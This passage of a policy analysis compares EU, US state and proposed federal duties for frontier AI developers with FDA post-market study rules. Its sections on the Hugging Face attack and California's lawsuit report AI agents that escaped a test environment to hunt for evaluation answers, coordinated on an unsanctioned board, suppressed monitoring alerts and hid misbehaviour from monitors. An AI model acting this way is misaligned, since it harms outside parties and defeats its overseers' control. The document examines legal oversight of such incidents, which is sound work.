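Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' cooperation for access to their models. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it. By 31 July, the Commission was also talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving their models, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

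The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. A Commission spokesman said in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

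In October, the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

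Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The last two are also the main subjects of Measure 3.5. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

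It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the rules apply to models that escape from a testing environment. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter have suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. Even if that argument succeeded, it would not settle how much testing a developer must do once a model is on sale.

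According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Enforcement is uncertain partly because the AI Office may not have enough staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe similarly reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

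The office can also get help from outside. The European Commission has set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. The Commission has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may be the first to know that a company has stopped running its tests.

Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, other groups, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Enforcement could provoke political retaliation. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after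 it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

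## What American state laws require and federal bills would add

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to study a model after release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on severe AI risks that require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus behind this approach. Each developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise the developer for failing to follow it.

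### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

SB 53's duty to comply gives legal force to a framework that would otherwise be an ordinary corporate promise. If a developer writes that it will repeat its chemical weapons tests six months after every release and then skips one, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

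However, SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its framework says. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the company's use of outside assessors and its response to incidents, but it does not have to include a schedule for testing released models. If a company writes only that it "may" repeat its tests, the attorney general cannot enforce repeat testing.

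A company can also withdraw a promise. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification does not need an official's approval. The developer in the example could delete the six-month test in the fifth month if it published its reasons.

Two other duties keep released models under review only in part. The developer must publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If it does not substantially modify the model after that, it owes no further report, even if other people connect the model to more powerful tools. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.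 These summaries cover the company's internal use of its models, not the public's use.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that skipped a repeat test required by its framework and then claimed to have run it could be in breach both for skipping the test and for the false claim.

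### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. After negotiations between the governor and the legislature, the act closely resembles SB 53. It also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but its deadlines and penalties are tougher. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office to oversee large developers within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

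Illinois's SB 315 also holds companies to their own frameworks, and it requires outside audits. The audits address a weakness of the other two laws, under which the state may not know when a company has broken its framework. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a promised test never took place, but skipping a test the company never promised would not be a breach.

None of the three laws expressly lets an official order a specific new study. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general sues over violations, but neither can tell a developer to test a released model against a new kind of attack. New York's office will have more expertise and a continuing relationship with the companies, which may make its informal requests harder to refuse. An Illinois auditor can criticise what a company did but cannot order a new experiment.

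### The attack on Hugging Face

The first major incident after SB 53 took effect happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack in a supposedly isolated environment. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), writing to OpenAI for a coalition of states, described how an agent exploited a software vulnerability to escape and reach the internet. The agent then spent several days breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

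*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. According to the public broadcaster KQED, the company detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

According to OpenAI, the models attacked because they had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. METR, which investigated in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

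Repeating tests on released models would not have prevented this, because the danger arose inside the company during an evaluation. But the incident does show why a law's definitions matter. Under SB 53 as enacted, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI system could therefore spend days inside another company's servers without meeting either of these parts of the definition.

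A third part covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue about whether this part applied. The remaining part requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A regulator that relied only on incident reports might never have received one in this case.

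### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The reported claims rest on two older, broader bodies of law, not on SB 53. Boone reports that the first is public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that this could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

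The second is the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which relays reports by the Guardian and the BBC. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because it had built models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and hid their misbehaviour from monitors.

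Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also described the July attack as one of 80 known incidents involving loss of control, though the coverage does not include how he counted them.

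California wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices, give up any profits from the risky ones and pay civil penalties. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. The case is less than three weeks old, and the state has not yet proved its allegations.

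The deception claim could matter for post-release studies. A company might escape SB 53 by leaving a test out of its framework, but if it told customers that it keeps testing its models after release and then didn't, the state could try to punish the misleading statement. This would not create a duty to run the test, but it would give the company a reason to either keep the promise or stop making it.

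If California wins its lawsuit against OpenAI, the judge could in principle order particular tests, which no official can demand under SB 53. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and the case would probably go to appeal. California would also have to show unlawful conduct first, whereas the FDA can require a drug study when it has reason to suspect a serious risk.

Other states have asked for information. Alabama, which had joined the coalition letter, issued a subpoena on 24 August as part of its own investigation into OpenAI's oversight and safeguards, as the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced. A subpoena can make a company hand over existing test results, but there will be none if the company never ran the relevant test.

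### What the July FRONTIER Act would require

Of the federal proposals with a detailed public text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) comes closest to creating a power to order new work on a released model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not enacted it, and Trahan has since produced a revised version.

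The July text puts a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of most of the system. It sorts developers that have trained a model above the computing threshold into three tiers. Each tier has the duties of the tier below plus its own. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
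| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on new and substantially modified models; report incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; get an annual outside audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed assessor for continuing assessments |

Section 4 would extend the states' approach nationwide. Large developers would have to comply with their own frameworks, justify material changes to them within 30 days and send summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had substantially complied with its framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, and the company could not tie the auditor's pay to the result.

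The bill would also close the gap in the definition of an incident by including loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have counted as an incident.

### Six-monthly assessments and supplemental reports

Section 5 requires each very large developer to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. Beyond checking whether the company kept its promises, the assessor would judge whether the framework itself was good enough, along with the company's governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it found.

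To meet the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a developer must reduce the risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An assessor must therefore weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

The assessor decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It must also send a supplemental report within seven days of determining that something important in its earlier work no longer holds. New information, new abilities in a model or material changes to it could lead to that determination in three ways:

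- an earlier finding that the developer was controlling the risk adequately is no longer valid;
- the corrective actions that the assessor recommended would no longer be enough;
- something that the developer told the Under Secretary in response to an earlier report is no longer accurate, or is materially misleading.

Each report starts a series of deadlines for the developer and the assessor.

| Step | After a regular report | After a supplemental report |
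|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the assessor how it is responding to the recommendations | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| Assessor gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate | Within 7 days of the developer's response | Within 7 days of the developer's response |
| Developer sends the Under Secretary its own report, with the assessor's opinion | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |
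| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy | Within 30 days of receiving the report | No such duty |

Suppose an assessor gives a developer a favourable assessment in March, and in May university researchers publish a way to get past the model's refusals to help with chemical weapons. The assessor must tell both the developer and the Under Secretary within seven days of determining that its March finding no longer holds. This rule is weak because the seven days run from the assessor's determination, not from the researchers' publication. An assessor that took two months to consider the evidence would still meet the deadline, and the public might hear nothing until the next regular report.

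The developer must then describe what it has done or intends to do. Section 5 does not itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's regulations would cover when corrective action becomes mandatory. At least until those regulations applied, a developer could answer every report on time and leave the problem unsolved.

Assessors would have some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to implement. But the bill would protect licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

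### Ordering an extra assessment

An official need not wait for the assessor to act. Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary could require an ad hoc assessment "at any time", if it was necessary for one of three purposes:

- to reproduce or validate an assessor's findings;
- to evaluate whether the developer had carried out the recommended corrective actions;
- to monitor significant changes in risk, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification.

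In the example, the Under Secretary could treat the new way of getting past the model's refusals as a significant change in risk and order an assessment in May, even if the developer had not changed the model. SB 53's reporting duty does not cover that case. The Under Secretary's power also does not depend on anything the developer promised.

The assessment might not produce a new study, because the bill defines it as a "review" of the adequacy of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. An assessor might attack the released model with the researchers' method, but might instead read the company's records and interview its staff. An order to reproduce a finding would be harder to satisfy without running the tests again.

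The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments by regulation, and would approve assessors' benchmarks and methods before licensing them. Section 5(h) does not expressly allow the official to choose the test, the model version or the testers' tools in a particular case, and it sets no deadline for the result. A developer could object to a detailed order by arguing that the statute authorised only a general review. A clause giving the official those choices would remove that argument.

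A very large developer that refused to obtain an ordered assessment would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The same maximum would apply if the developer denied the assessor access or failed to answer the assessor's reports. A refusal that lasted a year could bring a penalty of up to $365 million, about 24 times the most the FDA can fine a drug company in one proceeding.

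The US Attorney General, or the attorney general of a state that had opted in to receive the reports, would have to bring a case for these penalties to apply. The Under Secretary could not impose them directly, whereas the FDA can impose its fines itself. If the assessor missed the six-month deadline through its own fault, it could lose its licence, and the developer would not be fined.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules for licensing assessors. Companies would have until a year after the first suitable assessor was licensed to retain one. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on the day the rules were due, the duty to retain an assessor would not begin until about 18 months after enactment.

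### Emergency orders

For dangers that cannot wait for an assessment, Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an *imminent catastrophic risk*. The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as SB 53. The harm must arise from a single incident of a specified kind, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model that put slightly more flaws into its users' code would probably fall outside this power, however large the total damage.

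The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before that, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide the matter and would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

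An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned ones, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a lightly altered copy under another name. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. If the weights were already public, it might not apply to independent users who had downloaded them.

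Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could also face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order would stay in force unless the court ruled otherwise.

Section 8 does not mention studies, but an emergency order could lead to one. Each order must state the conditions under which the Secretary would lift it. The Secretary could specify, for instance, that the model may return to the market once an outside assessor finds that a known attack no longer works. A developer that wanted to sell the model again would then have a strong reason to pay for the test. But the Secretary could issue an order only after finding that a catastrophe was possible and imminent, so the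 power would be little use for finding out whether a suspected danger was real.

### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 of the July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. These are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill leaves unclear whether "new" refers to duties that states create after the federal law or to any duty that the federal law does not contain. Courts might have to decide how much of the existing state laws survives.

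States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit rests on public nuisance and unfair competition, so the July text would apparently have allowed it to continue. A state might still sue a company over a misleading claim about its safety work, even if the state could no longer punish it for breaking the company's framework.

Obernolte's bill followed the draft Great American AI Act, which contained a three-year limit on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text had no such end date. By December, the sponsors of the leading proposals had given up on overriding stronger state laws.

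### The three proposals of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would test models and what a company would need before releasing one.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
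|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status on 4 December | Revised bill | Newly introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval of advanced models | Government-set safety standards |

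Trahan's revision, the least prescriptive of the three proposals, keeps the July bill's reliance on outside assessors. Without a federal safety standard, an assessor's criticism would carry less weight, because the company would not necessarily have broken a rule. Obernolte, who led the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, though Trahan has said she is still talking to him.

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that required developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It was introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, which carried Schiff's announcement. Prior approval could give the regulator the same bargaining power over follow-up studies that the FDA has before it approves a drug. To make later studies binding, the regulator would also need the power to attach conditions to its approval, and a penalty short of withdrawing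 the model for companies that ignored them.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Evaluators already working inside a company would be well placed to repeat a test later because they wouldn't have to negotiate access again. To do so without the company's consent, though, they would need the final text to give them authority over released models as well as those awaiting release.

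The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models by agreement, require developers to set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep to them. CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. These duties are continuing, so a company could break them long after a model's release, and an official would need regular measurements of the model to prove a violation.

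Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties, which would seem to include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Liability gives a company a financial reason to look for dangers in a released model but lets the company decide how to look. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

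The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. By then, newer models will probably have replaced many of those now in use.

### Where the bills stand

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. When its sponsors released their outline in November, Beyer said that they were seeking comments on the text from experts and working with the relevant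 committees.

The White House has meanwhile acted without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current practice of approving advanced models before release. A later administration could drop the audit requirement or the approval practice without a vote in Congress.

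## How each AI duty compares with an FDA requirement or commitment

The FDA's distinction between required and promised studies is a poor guide to the duties of AI developers. European law obliges a developer to keep assessing a released model but sets no date for a test, while a developer's own framework may set a date that no official can enforce. Six questions bring out these differences:

1. Who decides what the study must find out?
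2. What finding or event triggers it?
3. Is there a deadline?
4. Who receives the results?
5. What sanction follows a breach?
6. Who can change the duty or end it?

An authority must prove a breach before it can punish one, so it needs a clear question, trigger and date. If a company promises only to "monitor" its model, nobody can say when it broke the promise. Even a precise promise does little if only the company receives the results, because outsiders may not notice when there are no results.

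Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, notes that each developer sets its own thresholds, so the same evidence could halt a release at one company and change nothing at another. In Ayobami's reading, an earlier version of Meta's framework called for safeguards only once a model had every capability needed for a particular attack, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act on partial signs. A company with high thresholds can therefore promise to re-test "when a threshold is crossed" and not have to do so for years.

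### The answers side by side

The FDA requirement in this table is a safety study under section 505(o)(3), and the state law is California's SB 53. The answers for the FRONTIER Act are based on the July text. Representative Lori Trahan's office summarised an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

| Duty | Who sets the question | Trigger | Deadline | Who gets the results | Sanction | Who can change or end it |
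|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA requirement | FDA, after talks with the company | Reason to suspect a serious risk that existing data cannot assess | Dated milestones | FDA (the public sees the study's status) | Fines; ban on shipping the drug | FDA |
| FDA commitment | FDA and company together | A useful question that the FDA cannot make the company study | Dated milestones | FDA (the public usually sees the study's status) | None for skipping the study | FDA |
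| Company framework alone | Company | Whatever the company writes | Only if the company writes one | Company | None | Company |
| Framework backed by state law | Company | Whatever the company writes | Only if the company writes one | Company | Up to $1 million per violation | Company, if it publishes its reasons |
| EU duty without the Code | Company, but the Commission can find its methods inadequate | Systemic risk, throughout the model's life | None | Commission, on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU lawmakers |
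| EU duty with the Code | Company, within the Code's rules | Company's own trigger points; evidence that undermines its Model Report | Six months for reports on the most capable models; otherwise a "reasonable" time | AI Office | Same fines, if the company also breached the act | Company can revise its trigger points; only lawmakers can change the act |
| FRONTIER Act ad hoc assessment (not yet law) | Under Secretary orders it; an outside assessor plans it | Need to check a finding, a correction or a significant change in risk | None in the bill | Under Secretary and developer | Up to $1 million per day | Under Secretary |

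State law adds a fine and requires the company to explain its revisions, but it doesn't change any of the other answers.

An FDA commitment lacks only the sanction that a requirement carries. The FDA still helps set the study's question, receives the report and decides when the study is over. Few voluntary promises by AI developers give an outside body any of these roles.

The nearest parallel may be the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed with the White House in September 2026. It is a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026),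 calls the accord "nonbinding" and reports that the two sides agreed on 3 December to set deadlines for four of its main goals, including 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

Like an FDA commitment, the White House agreement sets dates and is made with a government body. But a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, without running any new tests on a released model. A statute also requires drug companies to report every year on the studies they have promised, and no similar statute backs the White House agreement.

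The ad hoc assessment comes closest to an FDA requirement because an official can start it without the company's consent. It is weaker on deadlines, and the public might learn less from it. People can request a drug study's final report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the U.S. House of Representatives bill exempts assessment reports from that act. The bill requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of each regular report, but does not clearly require this for ad hoc reports.

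### A re-test that never happens

Suppose a developer releases a model in January. In July, university researchers publish a paper showing that new software built around the model sharply raises its scores on tasks relevant to biological weapons. The developer had promised to repeat its biology tests within 90 days of such evidence. The deadline passes in October, and a year later the developer still has not run the tests.

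The largest possible penalty depends on several assumptions:

- The developer has annual revenue of 20 billion, in dollars or euros, and meets every size threshold in the laws concerned.
- It has no good excuse, makes no false claim to have run the tests and does not revise its framework.
- The authority learns of the breach at once and gets the maximum fine. A skipped re-test counts as one violation unless the law counts each day separately.
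- In the two FDA cases, the paper instead suggests that a drug causes heart attacks when patients take it with a newly introduced medicine. The company owes the FDA a study plan within 90 days, and the agency sends notice of the violation as soon as the company misses the date.
- In the FRONTIER Act case, the July text is in force. The Under Secretary reads the paper and orders an assessment within 90 days, and the developer refuses to get one.

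| Duty | Who could find out | Who could act | Largest fine after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA requirement | FDA, when the plan does not arrive | FDA | $15.1 million |
| FDA commitment | FDA, when the plan does not arrive | Nobody can punish the company | $0 |
| Company framework alone | Employees, and outsiders whom the company lets in | Nobody can enforce the promise | $0 |
| Framework backed by state law | Employees; the attorney general, after a tip or an investigation | California's attorney general | $1 million |
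| EU duty without the Code | Commission, if it asks | Commission | €600 million |
| EU duty with the Code | AI Office, from a missing or inadequate report | Commission | €600 million |
| FRONTIER Act ad hoc assessment | Under Secretary, when no report arrives | US Attorney General, or that of a state that has opted in | $365 million |

Regulators may not impose these maximum fines. The FDA fined nobody for a missed study in its first ten years with the power to do so, and by early December 2026 the Commission had only sent AI developers requests for information. California's maximum of $1 million is what a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes, so it is unlikely to influence such a company's decision. The European maximum equals about 11 days of that company's revenue.

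However, California's case would be easier to prove than the Commission's. The attorney general would need only the framework, the date of the paper and evidence that the developer had run no test. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention 90 days, so the Commission would have to argue that ignoring a published warning for over a year was a failure to assess systemic risk. That argument looks strong on these facts, but it would be much weaker if the developer had read the paper and written a two-page memo explaining why the result did not matter.

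The authorities also differ in how they would learn of the breach. The FDA expects a document on a certain day and can see if it is missing. No Californian official expects the result of a re-test, so the attorney general would probably learn of the breach only if an employee reported it. Ayobami gives the example of Google, which released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, although it had promised to report these publicly. Outsiders could see that the card was missing, but could not tell whether Google had done the safety tests that the card would have described.

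A signatory of the Code would find it harder to say nothing. If the model was still among its most capable, the signatory would have to update its report 12 and 18 months after release, both within the year of default, and base each update on a full risk assessment. The AI Office would notice a missing update, and could ask why a submitted one contained no new biology tests. If the developer had released a stronger model in the meantime, it might only have to update the report within a "reasonable" time.

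The July FRONTIER bill would also fine a developer up to $1 million a day for breaking its promise. Skipping the re-test for a year could cost up to $365 million, even if the Under Secretary never ordered an assessment. An annual audit would have to describe any material departure from the framework, so the government would not need a whistleblower to learn of one. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction ordering the developer to run the test, which may matter more than the fine.

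### What a broken promise could cost in a negligence case

The table shows a penalty of zero where no law backs the framework, because nobody has yet been harmed. If someone later used the model to make a weapon, victims might sue the developer for negligence and could use the skipped re-test as evidence.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts ask whether a company took reasonable care and a published standard helps to show what that involves. In a 1932 case, the court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, though most tugs had none. A radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for want of one.

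The same reasoning could apply to a 90-day re-test. The developer's promise would suggest that it considered the test reasonable and affordable. But the victims would also have to show that the test would have prevented their injuries, perhaps because a bad result would have led the developer to strengthen its safeguards. And a court would hear the case only after the disaster had happened.

### A third kind of duty

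A company framework backed by state law fits neither of the FDA's categories. Like a requirement, it is binding, because the state can fine a company for breaking it. But the company writes the framework and can change it without anyone's permission, so an AI developer in California can avoid a fine by editing its promise. In this respect the framework is weaker than an FDA commitment, which a drug company can ignore without paying a fine but cannot edit. The FDA continues to measure delay against the commitment's original dates.

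Suppose the developer in the example deletes the re-test from its framework on day 89. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so the public might not learn of the change until day 119, a month after the test was due. The attorney general could argue that the duty arose when the paper appeared and that the developer could not cancel it afterward. The developer could answer that it always complied with its framework, which no longer contained the promise on day 90. If the developer won, its maximum penalty would fall from $1 million to zero.

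A company still has reasons not to rewrite its framework whenever a deadline approaches. Deleting a biology test three months after a public warning would look bad, and the company would have to justify it in writing. Nor would the deletion protect the company from a negligence suit, because the tugboat owner lost over a missing radio even though he had never promised anyone he would carry one.

How companies respond will show whether this kind of duty is worth having. If it works, companies will probably leave dated promises in their frameworks, perhaps add new ones, and meet them more often than they met the old voluntary ones. If it fails, they will replace dates with vague wording or move their firmest promises into documents the law does not cover. The early signs are mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep separate documents for their legal duties and their wider promises, but Anthropic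 has published its Risk Reports on time. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will probably not show whether the duty works, because the reported claims rest on older laws.

Lawmakers could let companies keep writing their own frameworks but limit what they may leave out. The July FRONTIER bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would require a review of them at least once a year. If those requirements included a re-test within 90 days of serious new evidence, a company could no longer delete it. The bill does not list repeat tests among the subjects that a framework must cover, but the list is only a minimum. A developer might still challenge such a rule, and Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) describes this rulemaking power as "narrow". An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would similarly have required large developers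 to "publish and follow" their plans and let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum standards of quality, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Banking offers a precedent for such a change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the economic scenarios for their own stress tests. Ayobami describes how, after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve gave them three standard scenarios: baseline, adverse and severely adverse. Banks could still use their own models to estimate their losses. An AI regulator could likewise set the question and let developers run the test. For example, it could ask how well a released model performs on biology tasks with the best software then available.

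### No approval to withdraw

Comparing AI models with drugs is useful only if the two are alike in the ways that matter for enforcement. One difference is that the FDA can bargain with a company before approving its drug and threaten to withdraw the approval later, while no American statute gives an official either power over a frontier model.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes to change this with a system based on aircraft certification. Developers would need a regulator's authorisation to train any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. A successful model would receive a "deployment card" stating the conditions for its use and the safety measures that the developer must maintain after release. Running later tests could then be a condition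 of keeping the model on the market.

The power to approve a product does not by itself let a regulator require studies after approval. In 1938, Congress first made companies submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs, but it did not give the FDA a general power to require safety studies after approval until 2007. For almost 70 years, the FDA had to ask companies for most of these studies. A regulator can also enforce study requirements without relying on its approval of the product. The FDA can impose fines without withdrawing a drug, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model that it never approved.

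Without an approval process, an AI regulator's main problem would be a lack of information. The FDA starts with the trial data in the company's application, so its staff can often spot a gap in the evidence before the drug goes on sale. An AI regulator that had never seen a developer's test results might not learn of a gap until a university published a paper about it. A law could require developers to hand over their test results at release, even if the release didn't need approval.

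### Models replaced before a study ends

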